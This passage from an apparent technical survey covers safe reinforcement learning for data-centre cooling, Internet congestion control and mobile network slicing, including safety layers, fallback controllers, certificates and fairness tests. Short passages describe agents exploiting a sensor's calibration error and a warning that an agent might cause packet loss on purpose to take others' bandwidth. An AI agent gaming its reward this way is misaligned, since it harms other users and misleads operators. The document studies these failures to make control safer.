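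Limits written separately can contradict each other even when each is sensible. For example, one rule might require a flow of at least 1,500 gallons a minute for each running chiller, while another caps the total at 4,000. Three running chillers would need at least 4,500, so no flow satisfies both rules. BCOOLER sometimes had no candidate actions left after filtering, and it then returned control of the plant to the rule-based controller. This fallback is essential because filtering can't produce an acceptable action when every candidate has been rejected.

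The team also found cases where the rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER was forbidden to take, and worked with Trane to relax limits that were too strict. This makes the violation figures harder to interpret, because for part of the trial both controllers were breaking limits that the team later changed.

### A model that ignored the actions

The filter works only if the model has learned how actions affect the plant. Most of the early data came from the rule-based controller, which kept many settings the same. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and the predictions of BCOOLER's early networks often didn't depend on the actions at all. Such a model predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, so the filter passes either all of them or none.

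The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues changed one action at a time in the model's input and compared the change in its prediction with what engineers expected. For instance, two chillers should use more power than one at a heat load of about 700 kilowatts, but less at 2,800 kilowatts. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main test for deploying a new model.

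To improve the score, BCOOLER's developers removed most of the 176 available measurements and gave different parts of the network different inputs, even though this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. They also stopped training on the rule-based controller's records, because BCOOLER's own records covered a wider range of actions, although there were only about a tenth as many of them. The filter's predictions therefore depended on data that the agent collected by exploring in an occupied building.

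In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent to control a hotel's cooling in a simulator that predicted each unit's behaviour from similar moments in its records. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so the records linked open valves with hot rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. For most of the others, opening the valve had no effect in the simulator.

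### Sensors that drift

Temperature sensors lose their calibration over time, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. At one site, the 45°F limit applied to the sensor in the main pipe, and the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main pipe's reading to 45°F and saved energy.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F and the agent is exploiting the error. The correction can also suddenly become dangerous if a technician recalibrates the chillers' sensors, because the same setting of 47°F then produces water at 47°F until the model learns about the change. BCOOLER retrains every day, but each day adds only about 300 examples to its data.

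Automatic checks caught many other data faults, such as missing readings. The team found others only by watching the agent closely or by noticing that the plant had already gone back to the rule-based controller.

### Correcting an action instead of discarding it

BCOOLER searches through candidate actions partly because Luo and colleagues had difficulty building a policy network whose outputs would satisfy so many constraints. An earlier approach to that problem, the safety layer, moves a proposed action to the nearest one predicted to be safe. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues designed it for continuous actions, such as setting a fan's speed, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018).

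The layer uses a simple model of each quantity c that has to stay below a limit C:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state and a is the action, which may consist of several numbers. A small neural network calculates g(s), whose entries give the effect of increasing each of those numbers by one unit. An action's effect can differ between states, but within a state it is proportional to the action.

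If the policy proposes π(s), the layer looks for the action a that minimises ½‖a − π(s)‖² subject to c(s) + g(s) · a ≤ C. With a single limit to enforce, the answer is

a\* = π(s) − λ g(s), where λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s) · π(s) − C] / [g(s) · g(s)]).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If the proposal is safe, λ is zero and the layer changes nothing.

Suppose a server room is at 24.6°C and its limit is 25°C. The fan speed and cold-water valve are set to hold the temperature steady, and the action's two parts reduce the fan speed and the valve opening, in units of ten percentage points. Each unit of fan reduction raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees and each unit of valve reduction raises it by 0.4, so g = (0.3, 0.4). The policy proposes (1, 2), which would raise the temperature by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 degrees to 25.7. The excess is 0.7 and g · g is 0.25,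 so λ = 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8. The corrected action is (1 − 0.84, 2 − 1.12) = (0.16, 0.88), which raises the temperature by 0.4 degrees, to exactly 25.

The calculation is quick and needs no search, but the result lies right on the limit, so even a small error in the model can cause a violation. Designers therefore have to give the layer a stricter limit than the real one. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. If an action would break both temperature and pressure limits, correcting one may leave the other broken. Dalal and colleagues suggest combining related limits into one or using a slower numerical solver. The layer looks only one step ahead, which suits systems where a dangerous trend can still be reversed in the next step or two.

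Dalal and colleagues used data-centre cooling to motivate the method but did not test it there. They tested it on four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball towards a changing target or steered a spaceship between walls. For each task, they first trained the safety model on 1,000 episodes of random actions. The agent then learned with the safety layer in place and never touched a boundary in ten runs of each task. Agents that instead received a penalty near the walls kept hitting them at all six penalty-zone widths the team tried. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the safety layer learned a useful policy.

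The count of zero violations excludes the earlier random episodes, which ended whenever the agent hit a boundary. Operators could not collect such data in a live data centre. They could use existing records, but these may contain too few different actions, as BCOOLER's team found. Dalal and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation when they trained the model on episodes that each repeated a single action. The model predicted more accurately but made a worse safety layer.

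### Learning from records in production data centres

More recent work in operating data centres avoids exploration on the live system. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies entirely on past operating records and used them in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The servers ran a large video-sharing website, and each room had ten or eleven air-cooling units. The policy set the fan speed and valve opening of each unit it controlled. The training data covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000).

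To stop the agent from overestimating actions that are rare in the records, Zhan and colleagues keep the policy close to what the old controller did. In simplified form, training maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the predicted return, a is the recorded action and λ is now a weight that balances the two terms. If a fan ran at 60% of its speed, proposing 70% costs 0.1² = 0.01 and proposing 90% costs nine times as much. A further term requires the model's predictions to be consistent when it runs forwards and backwards in time, as many physical laws are. This helps the model with conditions that are scarce in the records.

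Safety enters through the reward. For each sensor in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, the reward falls in proportion to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25)),

where T is the temperature in °C. This is 0.31 at 24 degrees, 0.69 at the 25-degree limit and 1.31 at 26. The policy thus has a reason to avoid the limit before reaching it, but the term is still a penalty that enough saved energy could outweigh. Nothing like BCOOLER's filter tests an action against a predicted temperature.

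The data centre's operator also limited how many cooling units the policy controlled, starting with four in each room, then six, and finally all of them. While the policy controlled only four, conventional controllers ran the others and could compensate for some of its mistakes. The software averaged each command with the four before it, which prevented sudden changes.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 without exceeding the temperature limit. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy. The largest reductions, 20% and 21%, came from comparing autumn runs of one to two days, in which the policy controlled all units, to a few hours of conventional control in May. Comparisons between neighbouring days also showed a clear drop. In the first room, the 21% reduction saved about 5 kilowatts, roughly 1% of the servers' power use.

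Zhan and colleagues could take more risks in a small test room with 22 servers, so the results there show more about safety. They lowered the limit to 22°C and ran several methods for six hours at each of three loads. Their own policy never exceeded the limit, but two others did: CQL, a widely used method for learning from records, and CCA, an earlier learning method for cooling data centres. When they multiplied the temperature penalty by five and by ten, their policy still stayed within the limit and used a similar amount of energy. The exact weight of the penalty therefore mattered less than in many tasks, at least in one room with one cooling unit. In the production rooms, conventional control also kept the air below 25°C during a two-week comparison, so the limit there may seldom have been hard to meet.

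### Training and testing in simulators

Meta instead trains its cooling agent in a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how the simulator models the physics of the building, including its geometry, materials and equipment. The agent starts from recorded conditions, tries different actions in the simulator and learns to choose those with the best results. Engineers can also simulate extreme weather or loads that the records do not contain.

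The agent controls only how much air the fans supply. Separate control loops keep the temperature and humidity of that air within fixed limits. In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent reduced fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. By August 2026 the company had extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). These results are not evidence about liquid cooling, which most of Meta's newest AI data centres use.

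Zhan and colleagues argued that accurate simulators are too costly to build and that policies trained in them rarely work in real data centres. Meta's fleet is a strong counterexample, but its agent has a much easier task because it sets only one quantity, while Zhan and colleagues' agent sets up to 22.

A simulator can also test a policy just before use. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep a simulator up to date with live measurements from a data centre's cooling system. They use it to compare several learned policies, and experts then review the choice. This approach saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaking the system's service-level objectives. Zhang and colleagues added these checks partly because operators have become more sceptical of AI. In surveys the paper cites, the share who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to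 58% in 2024.

The savings from these projects look easy to rank, but they measure different things:

| Source | Reported saving | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | About 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | The plants' earlier performance |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy of the chiller plant | Rule-based control on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% | Cooling units' energy per unit of server energy | Conventional control at other times |
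| Meta | 20% | Energy of the supply fans | The previous airflow control |

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that operators may learn little from such figures about what they could save at their own sites. There is even less evidence on safety. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

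In the hotel project, Ali and colleagues stopped using their faulty simulator and instead train the agent on records every night. A fixed layer with no learned parts lets a valve command change by at most ten percentage points every five minutes. The agent runs in *shadow mode* on 104 cooling units, meaning the software logs its decisions but does not carry them out. After replaying sixty days of data, the team judged the agent fit to take control, but concluded that only an active trial could show whether it does better than the existing controller.

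## Internet congestion control with a conventional backbone and proofs

Each sender on an Internet link sets its own speed, with no central controller and without knowing how many others use the link or how much it can carry. *Congestion control* is the set of rules senders use to choose their speeds. Orca, a hybrid design from 2020, lets a learned policy adjust the decisions of a conventional rule. Canopy, a training method first circulated as C3, adds certificates, which are machine-checked proofs about the policy's decisions.

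### Why one sender's window affects everyone

Data travel in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. A sender's *congestion window* is the maximum number of packets it may have sent but not yet had acknowledged. A sender with a window of W packets and a round-trip time of T seconds sends W/T packets per second.

Suppose a link carries 1,000 packets per second and a round trip takes 100 milliseconds when no packets are queued. The link is then full when 100 packets are in flight, a number called the *bandwidth-delay product*. If senders A and B each have a window of 50, each gets 500 packets per second and no queue forms. If B raises its window to 150, 200 packets are in flight, and 100 of them wait in the router's buffer. The round trip now takes 200 milliseconds for both senders. Although A has changed nothing, its rate falls to 50/0.2 = 250 packets per second, while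 B's rises to 750. If the buffer held only 60 packets, the router would also have to discard some, possibly A's.

Linux's default rule is Cubic, a version of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Cubic enlarges the window until a packet is lost and then cuts it sharply, so it tends to fill any available buffer. In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) guidance *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, Duke and Fairhurst point out that this delays every connection through the link and is worst for video calls and games. They also want senders to stop if heavy congestion persists, or to slow down to one packet per round trip and then even less. Otherwise, the network can collapse under traffic it cannot deliver.

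Cutting the window in proportion to its size also helps even out the shares. Take two senders with windows of 80 and 20. If both add one packet per round trip, the gap between them stays at 60. If both then lose packets and halve their windows, the gap falls to 30. After a few such cuts, they have almost equal shares.

### Aurora, a fully learned sender

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, replaced such rules with a neural network called Aurora. At regular intervals, Aurora receives three measurements for each of the last ten intervals: how fast the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how many packets the sender sent for each one acknowledged. The network then adjusts the sending rate. An output of 1 raises it by 2.5%. The reward is

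10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, delay in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

Cubic slows down after any packet loss, including random losses on a wireless link not caused by congestion. In a test with 1% random loss, Aurora kept the link nearly full and Cubic did not. But Jay and colleagues trained Aurora alone on simulated links, and its reward doesn't account for other senders. If an agent and a rival equally share a link that carries 500 packets per second, the agent can take the rival's 250 packets per second and add 2,500 points to its reward. An extra tenth of a second of delay and a loss rate of 5% would each subtract only 100 points.

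Jay and colleagues warned that an agent trained alongside TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, because conventional senders would then back off and free up capacity. They also suggested returning to a conventional protocol in unfamiliar conditions. Rotman and colleagues later tested a similar switch, triggered by uncertainty, for video streaming.

### Orca's adjustment to Cubic

Orca keeps Cubic running. Cubic adjusts the window with every acknowledgement, and at longer intervals the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and sets

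window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window.

At a = 0, the agent leaves Cubic's congestion window unchanged. At a = −1 it multiplies the window by 2⁻² = 1/4, and at a = 1 by 2² = 4. If Cubic sets a window of 100 packets, Orca can therefore use anything from 25 to 400.

This is a wide range on a shared link. In the earlier example, if Orca quadrupled B's fair window of 50 to 200, B would take 80% of the link. The limits also apply to each decision separately. Cubic continues from the window the agent set, so two decisions at a = 1 can raise the window sixteenfold. Orca's window may therefore differ from the one Cubic alone would have set by much more than a factor of four, and no safeguard tests whether the result is safe.

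The Canopy paper reports two kinds of failure in Orca. When random errors of up to 5% were added to the measured queueing delay, Orca's link utilization fell by as much as 18%. On some links the errors improved its performance, apparently by disturbing decisions that were already poor. Orca could also get stuck at a low speed even though Cubic was raising the window. A small negative output is enough to cause this. If Cubic raises the window from 25 to 30 between two decisions, an output of about −0.13 puts it back at 25, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

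Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) observed a similar problem in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*. They ran single senders for 300 seconds on an emulated link whose capacity and basic delay changed every ten seconds. Orca's speed collapsed after a large increase in the basic delay, and the agent did not respond when more capacity became available. Orca estimates congestion partly from the lowest delay it has measured, so a longer route can look like a long queue. Cubic, the conventional rule inside Orca, performed best in this test, so Orca would have done better without its learned part. When the researchers varied random loss instead of delay, Orca performed well and Cubic performed badly. Including a conventional rule in a learned controller therefore does not guarantee that the controller will perform as well as the rule or be as safe.

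### How Canopy trains a policy

Canopy keeps Orca's structure and changes its training. At each training step, it calculates how well the current policy satisfies a stated property and pays the agent for the result:

1. *State a property.* The main one has two parts. If the queueing delay, on a scale from 0 to 1, has been at least 0.75 for the last few steps, the window must not grow. If it has been at most 0.25, the window must not shrink. An alternative property concerns noise: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay may change the window by at most 1%.
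2. *Propagate an interval.* Canopy replaces the measured delays with a whole range, such as 0.75 to 1, and leaves the other inputs at their observed values. It then calculates bounds on everything the neural network could output for that range, and from these the possible windows.
3. *Score the result.* The score is 1 if all the possible changes to the window are permitted and 0 if none is. Otherwise it is the share of the calculated interval that lies in the permitted range. Canopy's developers call this a distance, although a higher value is better.
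4. *Add the score to the reward.* The agent learns from (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × score, where λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. In the main tests λ was 0.25.

A very small network is enough to show the second step. It has one input, the delay d, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2d − 1), h₂ = max(0, 4d − 3), a = 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₁ − 0.15.

For d between 0.75 and 1, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Because h₁ has a negative weight, a is highest when h₂ is 1 and h₁ is 0.5, which gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. It is lowest when h₂ is 0 and h₁ is 1, which gives 0 − 0.5 − 0.15 = −0.65. If the last window and Cubic's new proposal are both 100 packets, the calculated windows run from 41 to 115. The property allows only windows up to 100, so the score is (100 − 41)/(115 − 41) = 0.80.

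In fact this network never enlarges the window. For this range of d, the formula simplifies to a = d − 1.15, which is at most −0.15. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, but h₂ is highest at d = 1 and h₁ is lowest at d = 0.75, and the delay cannot have both values at once. Splitting the range reduces the error:

| Delay | h₁ | h₂ | a | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.65 to 0.10 | 41 to 115 |
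| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.525 to −0.15 | 48 to 81 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.40 to −0.025 | 57 to 97 |

Both halves now pass, which proves the property for the whole range. A pass is always reliable, but a failure may only mean that the bounds are too loose. The proof holds only for the moment when Canopy calculates it. For example, if the last window was 100 and Cubic now proposes 120, the upper half of the range allows windows of up to 116 and no longer passes.

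Canopy describes making the property a constraint as preferable but too hard to solve, so it adds the score to the reward with a fixed weight. As with any fixed penalty, the agent can still trade the property for performance, so the trained policy may not satisfy the property everywhere.

### How often the certificates held

In the tests published under the name C3, the developers compared the new policy with Orca on 22 patterns of changing link capacity. Eighteen were synthetic, and the others came from real networks, including commercial mobile ones. At every decision they split the range of delays into fifty parts and tried to certify each part:

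| Measure | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts certified, long queue | 24% to 44% | 54% to 69% |
| Parts certified, short queue | 14% to 43% | 67% to 75% |
| Decisions certified in full, noise | under 5% | 44% to 70% |

For the two queue conditions, C3 had a full certificate, or proof, for 50% to 71% of its decisions, depending on the condition and the type of link. This was up to 6.5 times Orca's rate. The tests used the certificates only to evaluate the policy, not to block any of its actions.

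The training also improved measured performance. C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. Errors of 5% in the measured delay reduced C3's use of the link by at most 2%. But on highly variable links with large buffers, C3 used 7.5% less of the capacity than Orca because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up.

The weight λ controls this trade-off. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by another 42% and link use by about 10%. Training was also slower than Orca's, at about 6 rounds per second with the delay range split into five parts, compared with about 30 for Orca.

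The developers also tracked Orca's score for the property during its ordinary training, and the score fell as Orca's reward rose. Training for performance alone led Orca away from the property, even though it might seem like good sense that any competent policy would acquire.

### From one decision to a whole connection

A policy could pass all of these certificates and still serve its users badly. A controller that never changes its window satisfies both parts of the main property, because it never enlarges the window when the queue is long or shrinks it when the queue is short. On the link from the first example, a constant window of 400 would keep 300 packets waiting forever if the buffer were large enough, and a constant window of 5 would use only 5% of the link.

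The property also applies only when all the recent delays are high or all are low, so a delay that swings between 0.7 and 0.8 never triggers it. The rule on noise limits the error in each decision to 1%, but Cubic builds on the resulting window, so errors can compound. A hundred upward errors of 1% would multiply the window by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Canopy argues that limiting each error makes such a build-up less likely, which is plausible but not proven.

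Obeying the property may sometimes be a mistake. Suppose the route changes and the basic round trip rises from 20 to 200 milliseconds. A link that carries 1,000 packets per second now needs 200 packets in flight instead of 20. If the sender calculates queueing delay from the lowest round trip it has seen, it counts the extra 180 milliseconds as queueing delay. The property then forbids a larger window, so the sender stays at 20 packets and uses a tenth of the link's capacity.

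A proof about a whole connection needs a model of how the network responds to each decision. Proofs about grid voltage controllers can use a model from physics, but a network model would require strong assumptions, so Canopy leaves such proofs to future work. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved properties of long runs for Aurora by assuming that network conditions stay excellent or stay poor.

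The earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, searched for violations within a limited number of decisions, so it could not rule out later ones. Its successor, whiRL 2.0, searches for a run of k decisions, starting from any state, in which Aurora never does what it should. If no such run exists, Aurora must do the right thing at least once in every k decisions, however long the connection lasts. With k = 2, the tool proved in a few seconds that Aurora keeps raising its rate under excellent conditions. The proof that Aurora keeps lowering its rate under poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

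Yet Aurora failed the corresponding test for single decisions, because it sometimes lowered its rate under excellent conditions. The constant window passes every test of a single decision but never adapts. Neither kind of proof can therefore replace the other. Even the proofs about long runs do not cover what happens when Aurora's own rate increases fill the link and end the excellent conditions.

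A proof about one trained network also gives little information about another. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and looked for cases in which a copy failed to slow down despite heavy packet loss. The failures depended on how much the loss varied within the recent history for some copies, and on how high it was for others.

Most of these earlier checks covered situations that experts had chosen, such as excellent or very poor conditions. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) instead checked broad ranges of inputs. They took a retrained Aurora with nine inputs and asked whether small changes in its measurements could wrongly switch its decision between speeding up and slowing down. All three of their properties held when the check covered 70% of each input's range, but all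 three failed at 100%. The 70% check covered only about 4% of all input combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), although many of the remaining combinations may never occur on a real network.

All these tools check after training whether a property holds. If it fails, an engineer can add the failing cases to the training data and train again. Unlike Canopy's graded score, though, a yes-or-no result gives the agent no signal about whether it is getting closer to satisfying the property.

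### Sharing a link with conventional senders

Canopy's properties concern only the sender's own window and delay, and each C3 test used a single connection. The properties and tests therefore don't show whether a certified sender would take capacity from other senders sharing the link.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora senders on one link with a large buffer, and one sender took all the bandwidth. Orca inherits some fairness from Cubic, but Liao and colleagues suspect that its learned part weakens this by suppressing the response to loss. In the earlier example with windows of 80 and 20, Cubic might cut them to 40 and 10 after a loss. If the larger sender's agent then chooses a = 0.5, its window returns to 80 while the other stays at 10, so the gap grows from 60 to 70.

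Mazilu and colleagues measured such effects on emulated networks, in experiments that lasted 404 hours and covered 6,270 connections. They tested Orca and two other learned senders. Sage learned from recordings of conventional algorithms, and Astraea is a design by Liao and colleagues that includes fairness in the reward. The comparison also included BBRv3, a conventional algorithm from Google. When each shared a link with one Cubic sender, the outcome depended heavily on the size of the buffer:

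| Sender | Buffer of 0.2 × the bandwidth-delay product | Buffer of 1 × | Buffer of 4 × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Starves Cubic | Depends on which starts first | Mostly yields to Cubic |
| Sage | Takes more than Cubic, varies widely | Yields most of the link | Yields most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even at most delays | Yields, more so at long delays | Yields almost everything at long delays |
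| BBRv3 | Dominates Cubic | Dominates Cubic | More even, especially at long delays |

With a small buffer and several Cubic senders, Orca got nearly a hundred times the throughput of the average Cubic sender, and Astraea got at least ten times as much. In the largest buffer, an Orca sender that joined after Cubic got almost no throughput. Cubic had already filled the buffer, so Orca never observed the link's true delay or capacity.

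A sender cannot see the size of the buffer, so the same software may take too much bandwidth from competing flows on one route and get too little on another. BBRv3, a conventional algorithm, can also be unfair, so learning is not the only cause. But engineers can usually trace a conventional algorithm's unfairness to a particular rule and correct that rule, whereas Mazilu and colleagues could offer only plausible explanations for the learned policies' behaviour.

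### Training for fairness

A common measure of fairness is Jain's index. For N senders with throughputs x₁ to x_N it is

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²),

which is 1 for equal shares and 1/N if one sender takes everything. Two senders with 9 and 1 units score 100/(2 × 82) = 0.61.

Liao and colleagues trained Astraea with several senders on the same link. The training reward depends on how evenly the senders share the link and how steady their speeds are, as well as on throughput, delay and loss. Once trained, each sender needs only its own measurements. In their tests, competing Astraea senders reached an average fairness index of 0.991.

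Mazilu and colleagues confirmed that senders using Astraea share a link fairly with each other under conditions like those of its training, which covered delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds and capacities of 40 to 100 megabits per second. Fairness fell outside those ranges, and at 200 milliseconds the first sender kept most of the capacity. They also noticed that the published test files switched on fair queueing, in which the router itself divides the capacity evenly. If the original tests used that setting, the router was responsible for part of the measured fairness.

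Simpler changes to the reward can backfire. In a course project based on a simplified simulator, Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, let versions of Aurora compete with Cubic:

| Version of Aurora | Throughput relative to Cubic's | Cubic's loss compared with having the link alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 times | 24% |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 13.0 times | 33% |
| Penalty for packet loss four times as high | 5.2 times | 12% |

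The penalty for taking too much made matters worse. Mbrice and Liu think this is because they had tuned it against another Aurora sender, not against Cubic. The last column also shows that the ratios exaggerate the harm. Cubic averaged 0.32 megabits per second next to the original Aurora, and a loss of 24% implies that it would have reached only about 0.42 alone. Most of the gap existed because Cubic used the link poorly even without competition. Each version was trained only once, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

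Other designs change the structure of the controller. In Jury, the neural network outputs a range of permitted changes to the sending rate, and a fixed rule picks a value from that range based on how much of the link the sender already seems to occupy. The network does not receive the link's capacity as an input, which should make it less dependent on the capacities used in training. According to its published tests, Jury shares links fairly even in conditions far outside those used in training. Mazilu and colleagues describe Jury but could not test it because its code is not public.

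Mutant has an agent choose among existing congestion-control algorithms during a connection, so one of those algorithms always sets the window. ORC learns online alongside BBR, which is meant to stop exploratory decisions that would do worse than BBR alone. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds hand-written rules to Aurora's training to discourage it from continuously raising its sending rate and becoming a "bandwidth hog".

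The remaining safeguard is a set of rules for the people who propose and deploy these senders. Duke and Fairhurst require anyone who proposes a new algorithm to the IETF to test it against the standard ones and assess whether it could starve them. The assessment must also cover added delay, loss and unequal shares. Operators should run an experimental algorithm only where they are actively measuring it and can switch it off. The guidance does not require a new algorithm to share capacity exactly as Cubic does. The IETF cannot enforce these rules, and Cubic and BBR both came into wide use on the Internet without its prior approval.

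## Mobile networks that must learn where the safe limits lie

A mobile operator controls the radio spectrum, cables and servers that all its customers share. It can divide this capacity into *slices*, virtual networks that each serve one kind of use, such as video streaming or the remote control of machines. Each slice has a contract that sets a service-level objective, such as 30 video frames per second. The operator tries to meet every contract with as little capacity as possible.

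Nobody knows in advance the least capacity a network slice needs. A video slice needs radio bandwidth, bandwidth on the cables behind the base station and processor time, and a shortage of any of them slows the video. The radio bandwidth it needs also varies with reception, which changes as people move. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) tested a controller that calculated allocations from simple formulas for delay and frame rate. It used more capacity than a hand-written rule and had a violation rate of 3%, while the rule had none. An agent can instead learn the limits on the live network, but it may have to cross them to do so.

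### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Dividing capacity among slices is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping a cost within a budget. In OnSlicing, the reward is minus the capacity a slice uses. The cost in each 15-minute period is the shortfall in service:

c = 1 − min(p/P, 1),

where p is the slice's performance and P is the promised level. A video slice that delivers 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over a day, written c̄, must not exceed a limit d, which is 0.05.

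*Primal-dual learning* turns this limit into a penalty whose weight λ, the multiplier, changes during training. The policy π is trained to maximise

L(π, λ) = E[Σ r] − λ(E[c̄] − d),

and the multiplier is then updated by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + ε(c̄ − d)),

where ε sets the size of the step. The two steps alternate. Here are three days with ε = 20:

| Day | λ | Average cost | Cost minus limit | λ for the next day |
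|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 2.2 |

The designer no longer has to guess the right weight. But the multiplier λ rises only after the slice has exceeded its limit, as it did on days 1 and 2, and a good third day does not make up for the bad service on those days. A larger ε speeds up the response, but λ can overshoot. The agent then wastes capacity until λ falls, and violations return.

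Because the limit applies to an average over the day, it also allows an hour without any service, which gives a daily average of 4/96, or about 0.042, if the rest of the day is perfect.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent with a fixed penalty had a violation rate of more than 30% while learning. OnSlicing uses a multiplier and adds two safeguards. Before an agent goes live, it learns to imitate the hand-written rule from records of the rule's decisions. It therefore starts out performing about as well as the rule, whereas an agent trained from scratch used more capacity and gave worse service than the rule for the first twenty rounds of training.

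The rule also serves as the fallback policy. It takes over for the rest of the day when

(cost so far) + μ + ησ ≥ T × d,

where T is the number of periods in a day. A neural network predicts the cost the rule would incur until midnight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and η sets how cautious the switch is. With 96 periods, the day's budget is 96 × 0.05 = 4.8. Suppose the cost so far is 3.5, μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.3. With η = 2 the sum is 4.9 and the rule takes over. With η = 0 it is 4.3 and the agent continues. Mao's load balancer switches when a queue has already reached its limit, but OnSlicing tries to switch while the rule can still finish the day within budget.

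Liu and colleagues built a small mobile network with real radios and three smartphones in a shielded cage. Its slices carried augmented reality, video and remote control, with traffic based on an Italian operator's records. Averages over the learning period show what the switch contributed:

| Version of OnSlicing | Capacity used | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on predicted cost | 29.1% | 0.06% |
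| Switches once the budget is spent | 30.8% | 0.33% |
| Never switches | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Switches on predictions with heavy added noise | 52.9% | 1.03% |

Good predictions prevented most violations without using more capacity. With noisy predictions, the system used about as much capacity as the rule alone, so most of the saving disappeared.

After training, the agents used 20.2% of capacity without violations, compared with 52.2% for the rule, a reduction of 61%. Liu and colleagues tuned only two or three settings per slice, so a better rule might narrow this gap. There is also no proof that OnSlicing will stay within the budget. The cost predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and the rule can restore a slice's performance only if the network has enough capacity. In a separate comparison, the violation rate was zero on the 5G network but 0.66% on the slower 4G network, which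 could not carry the peak traffic.

Each slice has its own agent, so the agents can together request more than the network has. Scaling down all the requests led to a violation rate of 3.66%. OnSlicing instead attaches a price β to each resource and updates it much like the multiplier:

β ← max(0, β + ε(total requested − capacity)).

Agents revise their requests in response to the prices until the total fits, which took 1.8 rounds on average. With this method, the violation rate after training was zero.

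### Mapping the safe region

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, separate finding the safe limits from finding a good policy. Their method, COL, identifies which settings are safe but does not run the network. A reinforcement learning agent could then choose among those settings. A setting counts as safe if the network meets its requirements with at least a chosen probability δ.

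COL assumes that engineers know which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. They record this in a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. The graph for the test network has 220 variables and 367 arrows.

The graph helps separate causes from coincidences in the records. Suppose that with one processor core, the power limit is met 90% of the time after a low allocation and 60% of the time after a high one. If 80% of the one-core records followed a high allocation, the raw average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. But if high and low allocations are equally common overall, choosing one core would meet the limit 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 of the time. The graph shows that the average must be corrected for the previous allocation. The hotel simulator described earlier had a similar problem, in which open valves appeared to go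 with hot rooms.

COL then widens the region in steps:

1. From the records, it estimates each setting's probability m of meeting the requirements, and a margin κ that reflects the uncertainty. A statistical model called a Gaussian process gives similar estimates to nearby settings.
2. It includes a setting in the region only if m − κ ≥ δ. With δ = 0.8, a setting with m = 0.95 and κ = 0.10 qualifies, but one with m = 0.90 and κ = 0.15 does not.
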